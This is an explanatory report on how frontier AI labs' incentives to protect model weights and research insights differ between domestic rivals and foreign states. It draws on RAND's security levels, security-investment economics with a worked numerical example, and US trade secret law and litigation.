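# How AI labs' incentives to guard their models differ between domestic competitors and foreign states

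## What AI labs protect, and from whom

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power, data and research, and most of what the company gets for its money is information: a very large file containing the trained model, some code, and what its staff have learned. A thief can copy this information without removing the original. Rival companies want these secrets because they would save years of work, and foreign governments want them for the same reason and to increase national power. How much a lab should spend on guarding its secrets depends a good deal on whom it expects to keep out.

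### Weights, insights and outputs

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the restrictions or monitoring that its maker imposes on customers.

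The size of model weights helps labs protect them. The file for a frontier model already ran to terabytes in 2024, and it is hard to move that much data out of a building or across a network unnoticed. A lab can also keep every copy on a small number of servers and let staff work with the model through software that never gives them the file. All this makes theft harder, but still possible. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

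Algorithmic insights are the research knowledge that a lab needs to build a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights report, counts among these insights methods for designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it more cheaply. To show how valuable these insights are, the sequel cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power required to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

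An insight is harder to lock up than a file because it can exist in many places at once. The same training recipe may be in code on a laptop, in internal documentation, on a meeting slide and in the memories of a dozen researchers. Some insights, such as a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, are hard to steal because of their size, but others fit into a few sentences. Participants in a workshop that RAND held for the sequel thought that an idea like the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The sequel finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Departing staff are a particular difficulty because they remember what they learned and may not realise that some of it is proprietary.

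The two kinds of theft also benefit the thief differently. Stolen weights provide one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. If someone had obtained it before its inventors published it, the advantage would have compounded with each new generation of models. But the thief would have needed the computing power, data and engineers to train those models. An insight is therefore most useful to someone already close to the frontier, which describes a rival lab or a state with a serious AI industry much better than a criminal gang, although a gang could still sell the insight to a better-equipped buyer.

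A third way to take something from a lab is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires no break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the technique as common and legitimate, and notes that labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The dispute is over companies distilling another provider's model against its terms. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

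Distillation copies what a model can do without taking its weights. Securing the weights does little to prevent it, because the copier works from answers that the lab sells. The 2024 RAND report distinguishes distillation from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from a large number of answers. The experts RAND consulted described extraction as anything from very easy to obviously infeasible. By then, researchers had used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models. This shows that partial extraction is possible, but they were far from recovering a whole model.

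### The adversaries

Five kinds of adversary come up repeatedly in discussions of lab security. Criminals want something they can sell or hold to ransom. Insiders are people the lab has let in, and they may act out of greed, grievance or conviction. Domestic competitors are other AI companies in the same country, with similar ambitions and subject to the same courts. Foreign companies may want the same things as domestic competitors but are usually harder to sue. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), for instance, reports Anthropic's complaint that companies abroad copied its models to strengthen rival products, which is a commercial motive. Foreign state services, meaning intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking groups, can draw on powers that no company has.

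These groups overlap. Insiders are defined by their access, and they may be working for any of the other groups. An employee who copies a design document might be planning to sell it, take it to a new job across town, found a company overseas, or pass it to an intelligence officer who has bribed or threatened them. A state can also train a promising candidate and have that person apply for a job at the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of a Chinese national who, according to prosecutors, uploaded a large American technology firm's proprietary information and left to start a technology company. A security team that catches someone uploading files may not know why the person is doing it or for whom.

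Some of what a lab buys to protect itself from rivals also protects it from states. Measures that make it hard for a single employee to steal the weights, for example, help whether the weights would have gone to a competitor or a government. The overlap stops at the more expensive defenses, which guard against attacks that a state can carry out but no rival would attempt.

### RAND's levels for model weights

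RAND's 2024 framework is the most detailed public attempt to say how much protection stops how much attacker. It rests on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, together with a review of published cases. From these RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that could help an attacker reach the weights. They fall into nine categories:

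- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access controls
- going around the access controls altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- unusual routes to data or networks
- physical access
- the supply chain
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the like

Money spent defending against one category of attack does little to prevent the others. A lab with excellent software defences is still exposed if it has forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine, or if an employee who needs money could be bribed.

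RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can commit to a single operation, and defined a security level for each class. A system at security level 3 (SL3) should likely stop attackers of the third class. The table lists the resources of each class, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them, and one example of what the matching level should stop.

| Level | What the attacker can bring to one operation | Example of what the level should stop |
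|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | A disgruntled employee trying to copy the weights |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
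| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | One of the few operations that a leading power treats as a top priority |

The definitions become more tentative as the levels rise. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The experts largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed strongly about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, and others thought no system would seriously slow the best-resourced states.

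SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to cover them, in the same class as criminal syndicates. RAND grouped the two because robust defence against each takes a similar level of investment, though the specific measures only partly overlap.

To place security measures on the scale, RAND asked experts to score how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A measure that counters a vector generally belongs to the lowest level at which the matching attacker scores above 1. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the bottom three classes and higher for at least one of the top two. A lab that cared only about criminals, insiders and commercial spies could reasonably leave those eight undefended, because only a lab that means to resist states has a reason to pay for defences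 against them.

### The extension to algorithmic insights

The July 2026 sequel applies the same method to research knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. They also define five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. Six of the vectors are new and specific to insights, and most of these exist because people can speak, remember and be overheard. The experts worried most about human intelligence gathering.

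Since a lab cannot gather its insights onto a few servers, the framework relies on dividing them up so that few people know everything. At the second level, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments, document classification and a programme for detecting insider threats. By the fourth, the lab screens people as they leave secure workspaces and imposes strict rules on foreign travel. The fifth forbids remote work on the protected insights. These levels are in addition to the ones for weights, and a lab can aim for a different level on each. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are mainly after the weights.

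An attacker's resources also matter less for stealing insights than the scale suggests. The experts judged several vectors feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs with $1,000. These vectors include former employees, misconfigured systems and ordinary deception of staff. In these cases the attacker succeeds because the defender slipped up, so the attacker's budget is a weaker predictor of whether the secret gets out. A company that can offer a researcher a good job may learn more than a skilled hacking team.

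### Where a domestic rival fits

RAND's classes rank attackers by capability alone, regardless of what they want or which country they come from. By definition, each class can do everything the classes below it can. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, but it is a sensible one for security engineers, because a defense has to withstand an attack of a given strength whoever carries it out.

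RAND's capability scale has no separate class for domestic competitors. The closest is the third class, which includes "industrial espionage organizations" alongside criminals and disgruntled staff. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, describes attackers as ranging from financially driven criminals to nation states, and an ordinary business rival does not obviously fall anywhere in between. A company that can spend $100 million on training a model could easily find the $10 million that RAND assigns to a fourth-class operation, but it lacks the legal cover, the power to intercept communications infrastructure, and the other resources of a state. It also has a good deal to lose if a court finds out. A rival's wealth is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave, and a lab that judges threats by the capability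 scale alone may misjudge this one.

The levels in both frameworks describe roughly what it takes to keep a given secret from a given class of attacker, but neither framework specifies which attackers a lab ought to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh the value of its insights, and their potential for misuse, against the cost of protecting them.

RAND noted in a 2024 report that AI labs had always had a commercial motive to protect their models, and that concern about national security was adding a second motive, the interests of the wider public. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, argues that the two motives call for different levels of protection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he writes that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property but currently bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromise could cause,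 and that a company that invests heavily in security while its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage. If he is right, labs may have the least reason of their own to worry about the attackers that are hardest to stop.

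## How a firm decides what to spend on security

Security spending rarely brings in revenue. Its return is the losses it prevents, so a manager who wants money for it has to estimate how likely a theft is and guess what it would cost. Much of the economic work on this decision starts from a model of how much a firm should spend to protect a single "information set", published in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). An information set could be a customer list, a strategic plan or, at a frontier lab, the file that holds a model's weights.

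### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model has four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no extra security.
- L is the potential loss.
- z is the amount the firm spends on extra security.
- S(z, v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z.

Gordon and Loeb define L as the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. They assume the firm can't change that probability. If a theft would cost $1 billion and there is a 50% chance that someone tries it, L is $500 million.

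Without extra security the firm expects to lose vL. Spending z cuts the expected loss to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

and the firm chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns: every extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should therefore keep spending while the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, and stop when it prevents exactly one. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the firm should spend nothing.

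Getting a number out of this requires a formula for S. One of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb's conditions allow is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. With this formula, the next dollar prevents vαL/(αz + 1)² dollars of expected loss. Setting that equal to 1 and solving gives the best level of spending:

z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

The first dollar, at z = 0, prevents vαL dollars of loss. So the firm spends nothing unless vαL is greater than 1.

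Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas. The power family generalises the formula above by raising αz + 1 to a power β, which is at least 1. The exponential family is S = v^(αz + 1). Under the exponential family, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm does best to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the best spending is zero when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Gordon and Loeb's example of a secret that is almost impossible to keep is a company's plan to sell one of its business units, which can leak through so many employees and contacts that watching them all costs too much. A research idea that dozens of people can repeat from memory seems similar, although Gordon and Loeb were not writing about AI labs.

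### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

The model's best-known result is that, for both families, the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss vL, or about 37%.

For the power family, let x = αvL. The best spending as a share of the expected loss is then ((βx)^(1/(β+1)) − 1)/x, and its maximum is (β/(β + 1))^(β+1). This maximum is 25% when β = 1 and about 30% when β = 2, and it approaches 1/e as β grows. For the exponential family, let x = −αvL ln v. The share is then ln(x)/x, which peaks at 1/e when x = e.

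Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every formula that met their conditions, and later work showed that it does not. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, but these departed a long way from the original conditions. Willemson then built one that stays within them. It starts from S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the spending that buys complete safety, and adjusts the tail so that the chance of a breach never reaches zero. The best level of spending can then come arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical requirement about smoothness, it can approach 100%.

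*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports that Baryshnikov and Lelarge later proved, independently, that the ceiling holds whenever S is log-convex in z. Roughly, this means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

The strongest kinds of security probably do not behave this way. Cutting a data centre off from outside networks may achieve little until the last connection is gone, and a lab has to buy a whole secure building or none. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result assumes no such fixed costs, because they model a firm that already has some security and is considering adding a little more. A fixed cost raises the share of the expected loss that a firm should spend if it spends at all, and if the fixed cost is large enough, the firm should spend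 nothing. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a lab should pay to reach RAND's SL5.

The model's empirical support is also hard to judge. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), Gordon and Loeb's own school, says the model has been at least partially confirmed in several settings. The analysis below relies on the model's reasoning about the next dollar of security spending, which is less fragile than the 37% figure.

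### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the model applies differently to two adversaries. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and S = v/(αz + 1) throughout.

Suppose a lab faces a domestic rival whose attack would succeed with probability 0.1. A theft would cost the lab 2,000, because the rival would use the secret to win the lab's customers. Ordinary security works well against this rival, so α is 0.05.

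The lab also faces a foreign state, whose attack would succeed with probability 0.3. Security spending buys much less protection against the state, so α is only 0.002. The private loss, which is the harm to the lab itself, is 500, assuming an intelligence service won't compete for most of the lab's customers. The public loss, which is the total harm, including harm to other firms, the country and the world, is 50,000.

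| Case | v | α | L | vαL | Best spending | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rival, private loss | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 10 | about 43 | 0.03 |
| Foreign state, private loss | 0.3 | 0.002 | 500 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Foreign state, public loss | 0.3 | 0.002 | 50,000 | 30 | about 2,240 | 0.05 |

The lab spends about 43 against the rival, which cuts the chance of a breach by two-thirds. It spends nothing against the state, even though the state is three times as likely to succeed, because the first dollar would save the lab only 30 cents, while saving the public $30. If the lab counted the whole public loss, it would spend about 2,240, but this would reduce its own expected losses by only about 123.

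The money spent against the rival also does little to keep the state out. If every dollar of the 43 counts against the state too, at the state's lower α, its chance of success falls from 0.30 to about 0.28.

The gap arises because the lab bears only 1% of the harm from a state theft and because security works less well against the state than against the rival. Changing one number at a time shows the effect of each. If the lab lost 2,000 to a state theft, as it would to a theft by the rival, it would spend about 48. The state's chance of success would fall only to 0.27, because the first units of spending barely slow a strong attacker. If the private loss stayed at 500 but security worked as well against the state as it does against the rival, the lab would spend about 35 and the state's chance would fall to 0.11. In this example, a somewhat larger private loss leads the lab to spend something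 but doesn't make it much safer. To be much safer at the state's α, the lab would have to act as though it bore a large part of the public loss.

Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model was not meant for national or public assets, or for losses that could be catastrophic. The model treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain loss equal to its average, and few people would see the two as equivalent if the huge loss were a disaster. Gordon and Loeb note that a risk-averse firm would spend more than the model recommends, so 2,240 may be too low, although the figure depends entirely on the invented inputs.

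### Shared defences and unknown odds

The example sets a separate budget for each adversary, although many of the same controls work against both. If the lab instead adds its two private losses together and chooses one budget to reduce both, the best budget is about 53, which is 10 more than it would spend on the rival alone. The state's chance of success then falls to 0.27.

So overlap gives the lab a small reason to spend more, and it gives the public some protection for free. But 53 is still far short of the 2,240 that the public loss would justify. Even this calculation is generous, since it assumes that all the money spent against the rival helps at least a little against the state. Some of it, such as legal fees for enforcing employment contracts, may do nothing against the state.

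Estimating the probabilities is a bigger practical problem. Gordon and Loeb admit that no simple procedure exists for finding the chance of an attack or the vulnerability of a secret. The University of Maryland report *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) points out that managers also can't observe the breaches that security prevented. A new product's value shows up in sales, but a year without a breach could mean either that security worked or that nobody attacked. The report adds that investors' emphasis on growth strongly biases firms towards projects that bring in revenue. Firms might therefore spend less on security than even their own interests justify.

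Ignorance could also raise spending if a frightened board overestimates the danger. The example allows for a fair amount of error, since doubling either v or α for the state still leaves the lab's best spending at zero. If both double, vαL rises to 1.2 and the lab spends about 24. For a state, α is probably the hardest input to estimate, because the experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the security levels meant to stop states.

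### Attackers who adapt

Gordon and Loeb treat the attack as given. They also assume that all decisions happen at once, so nobody in the model learns or tries again. Later researchers have relaxed these assumptions. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for example, extends the model to attacks that arrive in bursts.

For a lab worried about states, the more important change is that the attacker responds to the defence. Ebel and Mitra model this by adapting a RAND analysis of weapons deployment from around 1951. The defender spends first. The attacker then learns the chance s that any one attempt will succeed and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c, and a breach is worth G to the attacker. If s is 0.28, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 96% chance of getting in at least once.

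The defender can deter a rational attacker by reducing s to 1 − e^(−c/G) or lower, because even one attempt then costs more than it can be expected to gain. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the price of deterrence. In one of their illustrations, the potential loss and the attacker's gain are both 10, and each attempt costs 1. As the defender's spending rises from zero, the attacker's effort increases at first, peaks when spending reaches about 2.2, and falls to zero at about 6.9.

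They find that the defender's best choice is always one of three, labelled "all in", "some" and "none". A defender who goes all in spends enough to deter an attack. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can switch the best choice from "all in" to "none". For broad ranges of vulnerability, the best level of spending is well above the optimum in Gordon and Loeb's model and can approach the whole potential loss.

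The invented lab's two adversaries look even less alike when the price of deterrence is applied to them. If a successful theft is worth 1,000 to the rival and each attempt costs it 50, mostly in legal risk, the rival gives up once its chance of success per attempt drops below about 0.05. The lab can achieve this by spending about 21, half of what it spent when the rival's behaviour was fixed. If the theft is worth 5,000 to the state, which pays only 10 per attempt because no court will punish it, the state keeps trying until its chance of success falls to about 0.002. Reducing the chance that far would cost the lab roughly 75,000, which is more than the entire public loss.

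These numbers probably overstate how hard states are to deter. Ebel and Mitra treat each attempt as independent, but a failed break-in often alerts the defender and exposes methods the attacker wanted to use elsewhere. They also assume that the attacker knows the odds. Still, the model suggests that a rival is cheap to deter largely because it has a lot to lose if caught. A lab facing a state might do better to increase what the attacker stands to lose with each attempt, for instance through better detection, than to keep reducing the chance that an attempt succeeds.

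Hausken (2006) treats all outside attackers as competitors of the firm, whether they are terrorists, crime syndicates, agencies or other companies. In models like this, an adversary's nationality matters only because it changes the costs, gains and losses that go into the calculation.

### Losses that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others, so the firm leaves it out of its own calculation. In the worked example, 49,500 of the 50,000 public loss is an externality. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that cyberattacks and cyber theft create externalities, and that private companies may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society. The lab that spends nothing on defending against the state has not misjudged its own interests, and better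 information about its own risks would not necessarily change its decision. Whether real labs lose as little from state theft as the invented one does is an empirical question.

Researchers have studied several ways one firm's security affects others. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore helped establish the economics of information security, a field that studies security incentives. Hal Varian analyzed free riding, and Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analyzed interdependent security.

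Free riding means enjoying a benefit that someone else paid for. If one lab pays to uncover a state's hacking methods and warns the industry, its competitors become safer at no cost. Each lab then has a reason to wait for another to pay. The University of Maryland report describes the same pattern among firms in general, where more investment by one firm is likely to weaken others' incentive to invest.

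Security is interdependent when a firm's risk depends on the precautions other firms take. Two labs may rent computers from the same cloud provider, so an intruder who gets into the provider threatens both. Labs that share no equipment are also interdependent if they have independently discovered the same training method, because a state needs to steal it only once and can choose the weakest lab. The best-defended lab may then spend a great deal without stopping the state from getting the method, which weakens its reason to spend even before it considers the danger of falling behind its competitors.

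Externalities can push spending on security above the best level for society as well as below it. Ebel and Mitra point to work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on contagion in networks, which found that either can happen, depending largely on the nature of the externality. For example, a burglar alarm that sends the burglar next door benefits its owner at a neighbour's expense, so a street of homeowners could spend more on alarms than they would if they decided together. Labs could overspend in the same way if each were mainly trying to be a harder target than the others. That seems more plausible with thieves who will settle for any lab's secrets than with a state that wants one particular model.

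Customers usually can't see how much a firm has invested in security, which makes it hard for them to correct some of this by paying more for better protection. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients, when clients can't observe what the firms spend. The firms underinvest, even though they can try to signal their investment to attract clients. A customer choosing between two AI models faces a similar difficulty, and most of the people who would be harmed if a state stole a model aren't the lab's customers.

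*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes the same kind of gap. In its model of the AI industry, a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses may underinvest in safety because it does not receive the full value of its investment. The paper covers minor errors, such as a chatbot's bad advice, but not theft or catastrophe.

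## Domestic competitors: hiring, contracts and lawsuits

The domestic rival in the worked example was easy to deter because it had a lot to lose in court. Whether this is true of real AI companies depends on how secrets pass between firms in the same country and how courts respond. Most trade secret cases in court records concern people or companies that the owner had trusted with the secret, and few involve one company breaking into another.

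### Whom companies accuse

Almeling, Snyder and colleagues (2011), in *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts*, examined 394 written decisions by US federal trial courts. They used a random sample from 1950 to 2007 and all the decisions they could find from 2008. For each, they recorded whom the trade secret's owner had accused.

| Accused | 1950–2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
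| Current or former employee | 52% | 59% |
| Business partner | 40% | 31% |
| Unrelated outsider | 3% | 9% |
| Other or unknown | 7% | 5% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some cases involved both employees and business partners. The same team then coded 358 state court appeal decisions from 1995 to 2009, according to a summary by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2011). Littler, another law firm, gives the share of employees and business partners in that study as 93%.

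Almeling and colleagues concluded that a prudent company should concentrate on its employees and partners, and that worries about unknown foreign thieves may be overblown. Their data don't support the second conclusion. A company can only sue a thief it has noticed, can identify and can bring before a court, and an intelligence service will usually fail at least one of these conditions. Almeling and colleagues acknowledge that many thefts never lead to a dispute, a lawsuit or a written decision. So the figures are a reasonable guide to theft by domestic rivals, where there is usually somebody to sue, but a very poor guide to theft by states.

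Business partners, which the study defines to include suppliers, customers, licensees and joint ventures, account for about a third of the accusations. AI labs have many such partners, and although they can be selective, they need outside companies for money, computers and data. Two labs may buy training data from the same contractor, whose staff can learn what each customer is working on. Some partners are also competitors. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power while developing its own Gemini models. When Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several labs, Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using Scale.

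### Researchers who change employers

Employees are the largest group in the table, and AI researchers change jobs often. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies. At least 60% of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months joined a direct competitor, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

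Zeki also compared how many of these people each company hired with how many it lost. In 2025 Meta hired 3 for every 1 who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki relied on public information and may have missed people. An earlier analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), similarly found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

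Some of the people who move between labs are very senior. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's work on Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes Lilian Weng as the fourth co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines to leave within a year. It cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on using AI systems to improve later ones.

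Moves like these are legal and don't imply that anyone took a document. But the researcher still remembers what worked at the old lab and, just as usefully, what didn't. Lawyers call knowledge of what didn't work a negative trade secret. A lab that knows an approach has failed elsewhere can save the computing power needed to try it. Almeling and colleagues found only two decisions involving negative trade secrets from 1950 to 2007, and none in 2008, although they suspected that judges often dealt with such secrets without using the term.

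The law separates an employer's secrets from an employee's own abilities, but the line is hard to draw. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, says that facts an employee memorises at work can be trade secrets if they meet the legal definition, but it treats personal skills and talents differently. A researcher's sense of which training run is likely to fail could plausibly count as either a trade secret or a personal skill.

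### The civil claim and the two crimes

An American company that thinks a rival has its secrets can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which gave owners a civil claim in federal court. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets out most of what the owner has to show:

1. The information has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
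2. The owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.
3. It relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.
4. The defendant misappropriated it.

Misappropriation can mean acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. It can also mean using or disclosing a secret without consent, for example when the defendant knows it came from someone with a duty to protect it. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. They don't include reverse engineering or independent discovery, so a lab that arrives at a rival's training method through its own research has not misappropriated it.

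The Act also lets a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, order federal officers to seize property containing a secret without warning the other side, according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The judge must normally hold a hearing within seven days. Seizure could be valuable against a domestic competitor, but it's not much use if the files are already abroad.

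Theft of a trade secret can also be a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two offences that differ mainly in who is meant to benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) contrasts what a prosecutor must prove for each, and the U.S. Code's *§1831. Economic espionage* (2021) gives the current penalties for economic espionage.

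| | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets | Section 1831: economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner | No such requirement |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

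Theft for a foreign company's benefit can fall under section 1831 if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors the company. Otherwise it is ordinary commercial theft under section 1832. Prosecutors can bring both charges in one case, as they did against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

The fines for organisations rise with the value of the secret, which includes the research costs the thief avoided. An American lab convicted of stealing a secret worth $1 billion to it could face a fine of $3 billion. The maximum penalties are higher when the beneficiary is a foreign government, but they probably do less to deter that government, because prosecutors have little hope of collecting a fine from an intelligence service even if they catch the person who copied the files.

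### How much security the law rewards

The requirement to take reasonable measures gives a company a legal reason to spend something on security, since it can lose its claim if it does too little. Courts don't seem to require much, though. Almeling and colleagues found that judges considered the measures adequate in 22% of all decisions and inadequate in 13%, and mostly didn't decide the point in the rest. In 2008 the figures were 26% and 6%. They described the standard as relatively lax and said that ordinary business practice increasingly satisfied it.

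Almeling and colleagues also tested which measures predicted that a court would find the owner's efforts reasonable. The odds were almost 25 times higher if the owner had agreements with its employees, almost 43 times higher if it had agreements with business partners, and over 18 times higher if it restricted access to certain people. These figures may be inflated because the team had to drop some cases to use its statistical method. Courts also rarely listed everything an owner had done. Still, it is striking that two of the three measures are contracts.

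A signed agreement costs very little and is easy to produce in court. The third measure, sharing information only with people who need it, is also close to what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect at the second of their five levels for protecting insights. Once a lab has clearly met the legal standard, more security does not strengthen its right to sue, so only the thefts it prevents can justify the extra cost. A documented precaution can even count for more under this standard than a more effective one that leaves no record.

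A judge might expect stronger protections from a frontier lab than from a furniture maker. When Congress passed the 1996 Act, it noted that what is reasonable can vary between industries, and a secret worth billions could require more than a signed confidentiality agreement. But nothing in the definition of a trade secret requires an owner to stop a capable state, whose intelligence officers would not be deterred by such an agreement. A lab could therefore meet the legal test and still be easy for a foreign state to steal from.

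Even an owner with adequate security often loses. In the federal study, owners won about 34% of decisions on early court orders, such as temporary injunctions. When the accused party asked for judgment without a trial, it won 51% of the time. Owners still filed more than 1,500 trade-secret cases in federal courts in 2025, a new high, according to the legal data company LexisNexis.

### Non-competes and paid leave

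California largely forbids companies from stopping their staff from joining competitors, though doing so could prevent some of these lawsuits. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain someone from practising a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google in Mountain View, so researchers there can generally move directly from one lab to another, provided they take no documents. The DTSA also bars judges from issuing an injunction simply to prevent someone from taking a new job.

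Labs in California can still offer more money to keep staff, or shares that an employee forfeits by leaving early. In Britain, where courts will enforce a restriction they consider reasonable, an employer can also pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for a while. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used paid non-compete agreements of up to a year for some of its British staff.

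Paid leave works because research knowledge goes out of date. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as in the estimate RAND cites, a year-old training recipe needs about 2.8 times as much computing power as the current best. After a year's leave, a researcher is still useful to a competitor but offers less of an advantage. The former employer pays a year's salary for this, which could be cheap for a senior person. Leave only delays a move to a competitor, though, and does nothing to stop an employee from passing documents to a foreign service while still at the lab.

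### xAI against OpenAI and Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried to hold OpenAI responsible for what former xAI employees allegedly took with them. It sued in September 2025, alleging that they had left for OpenAI with source code and other confidential information. On 24 February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case but allowed xAI to try again. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes her explanation: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she observed that xAI had instead pointed to eight former employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

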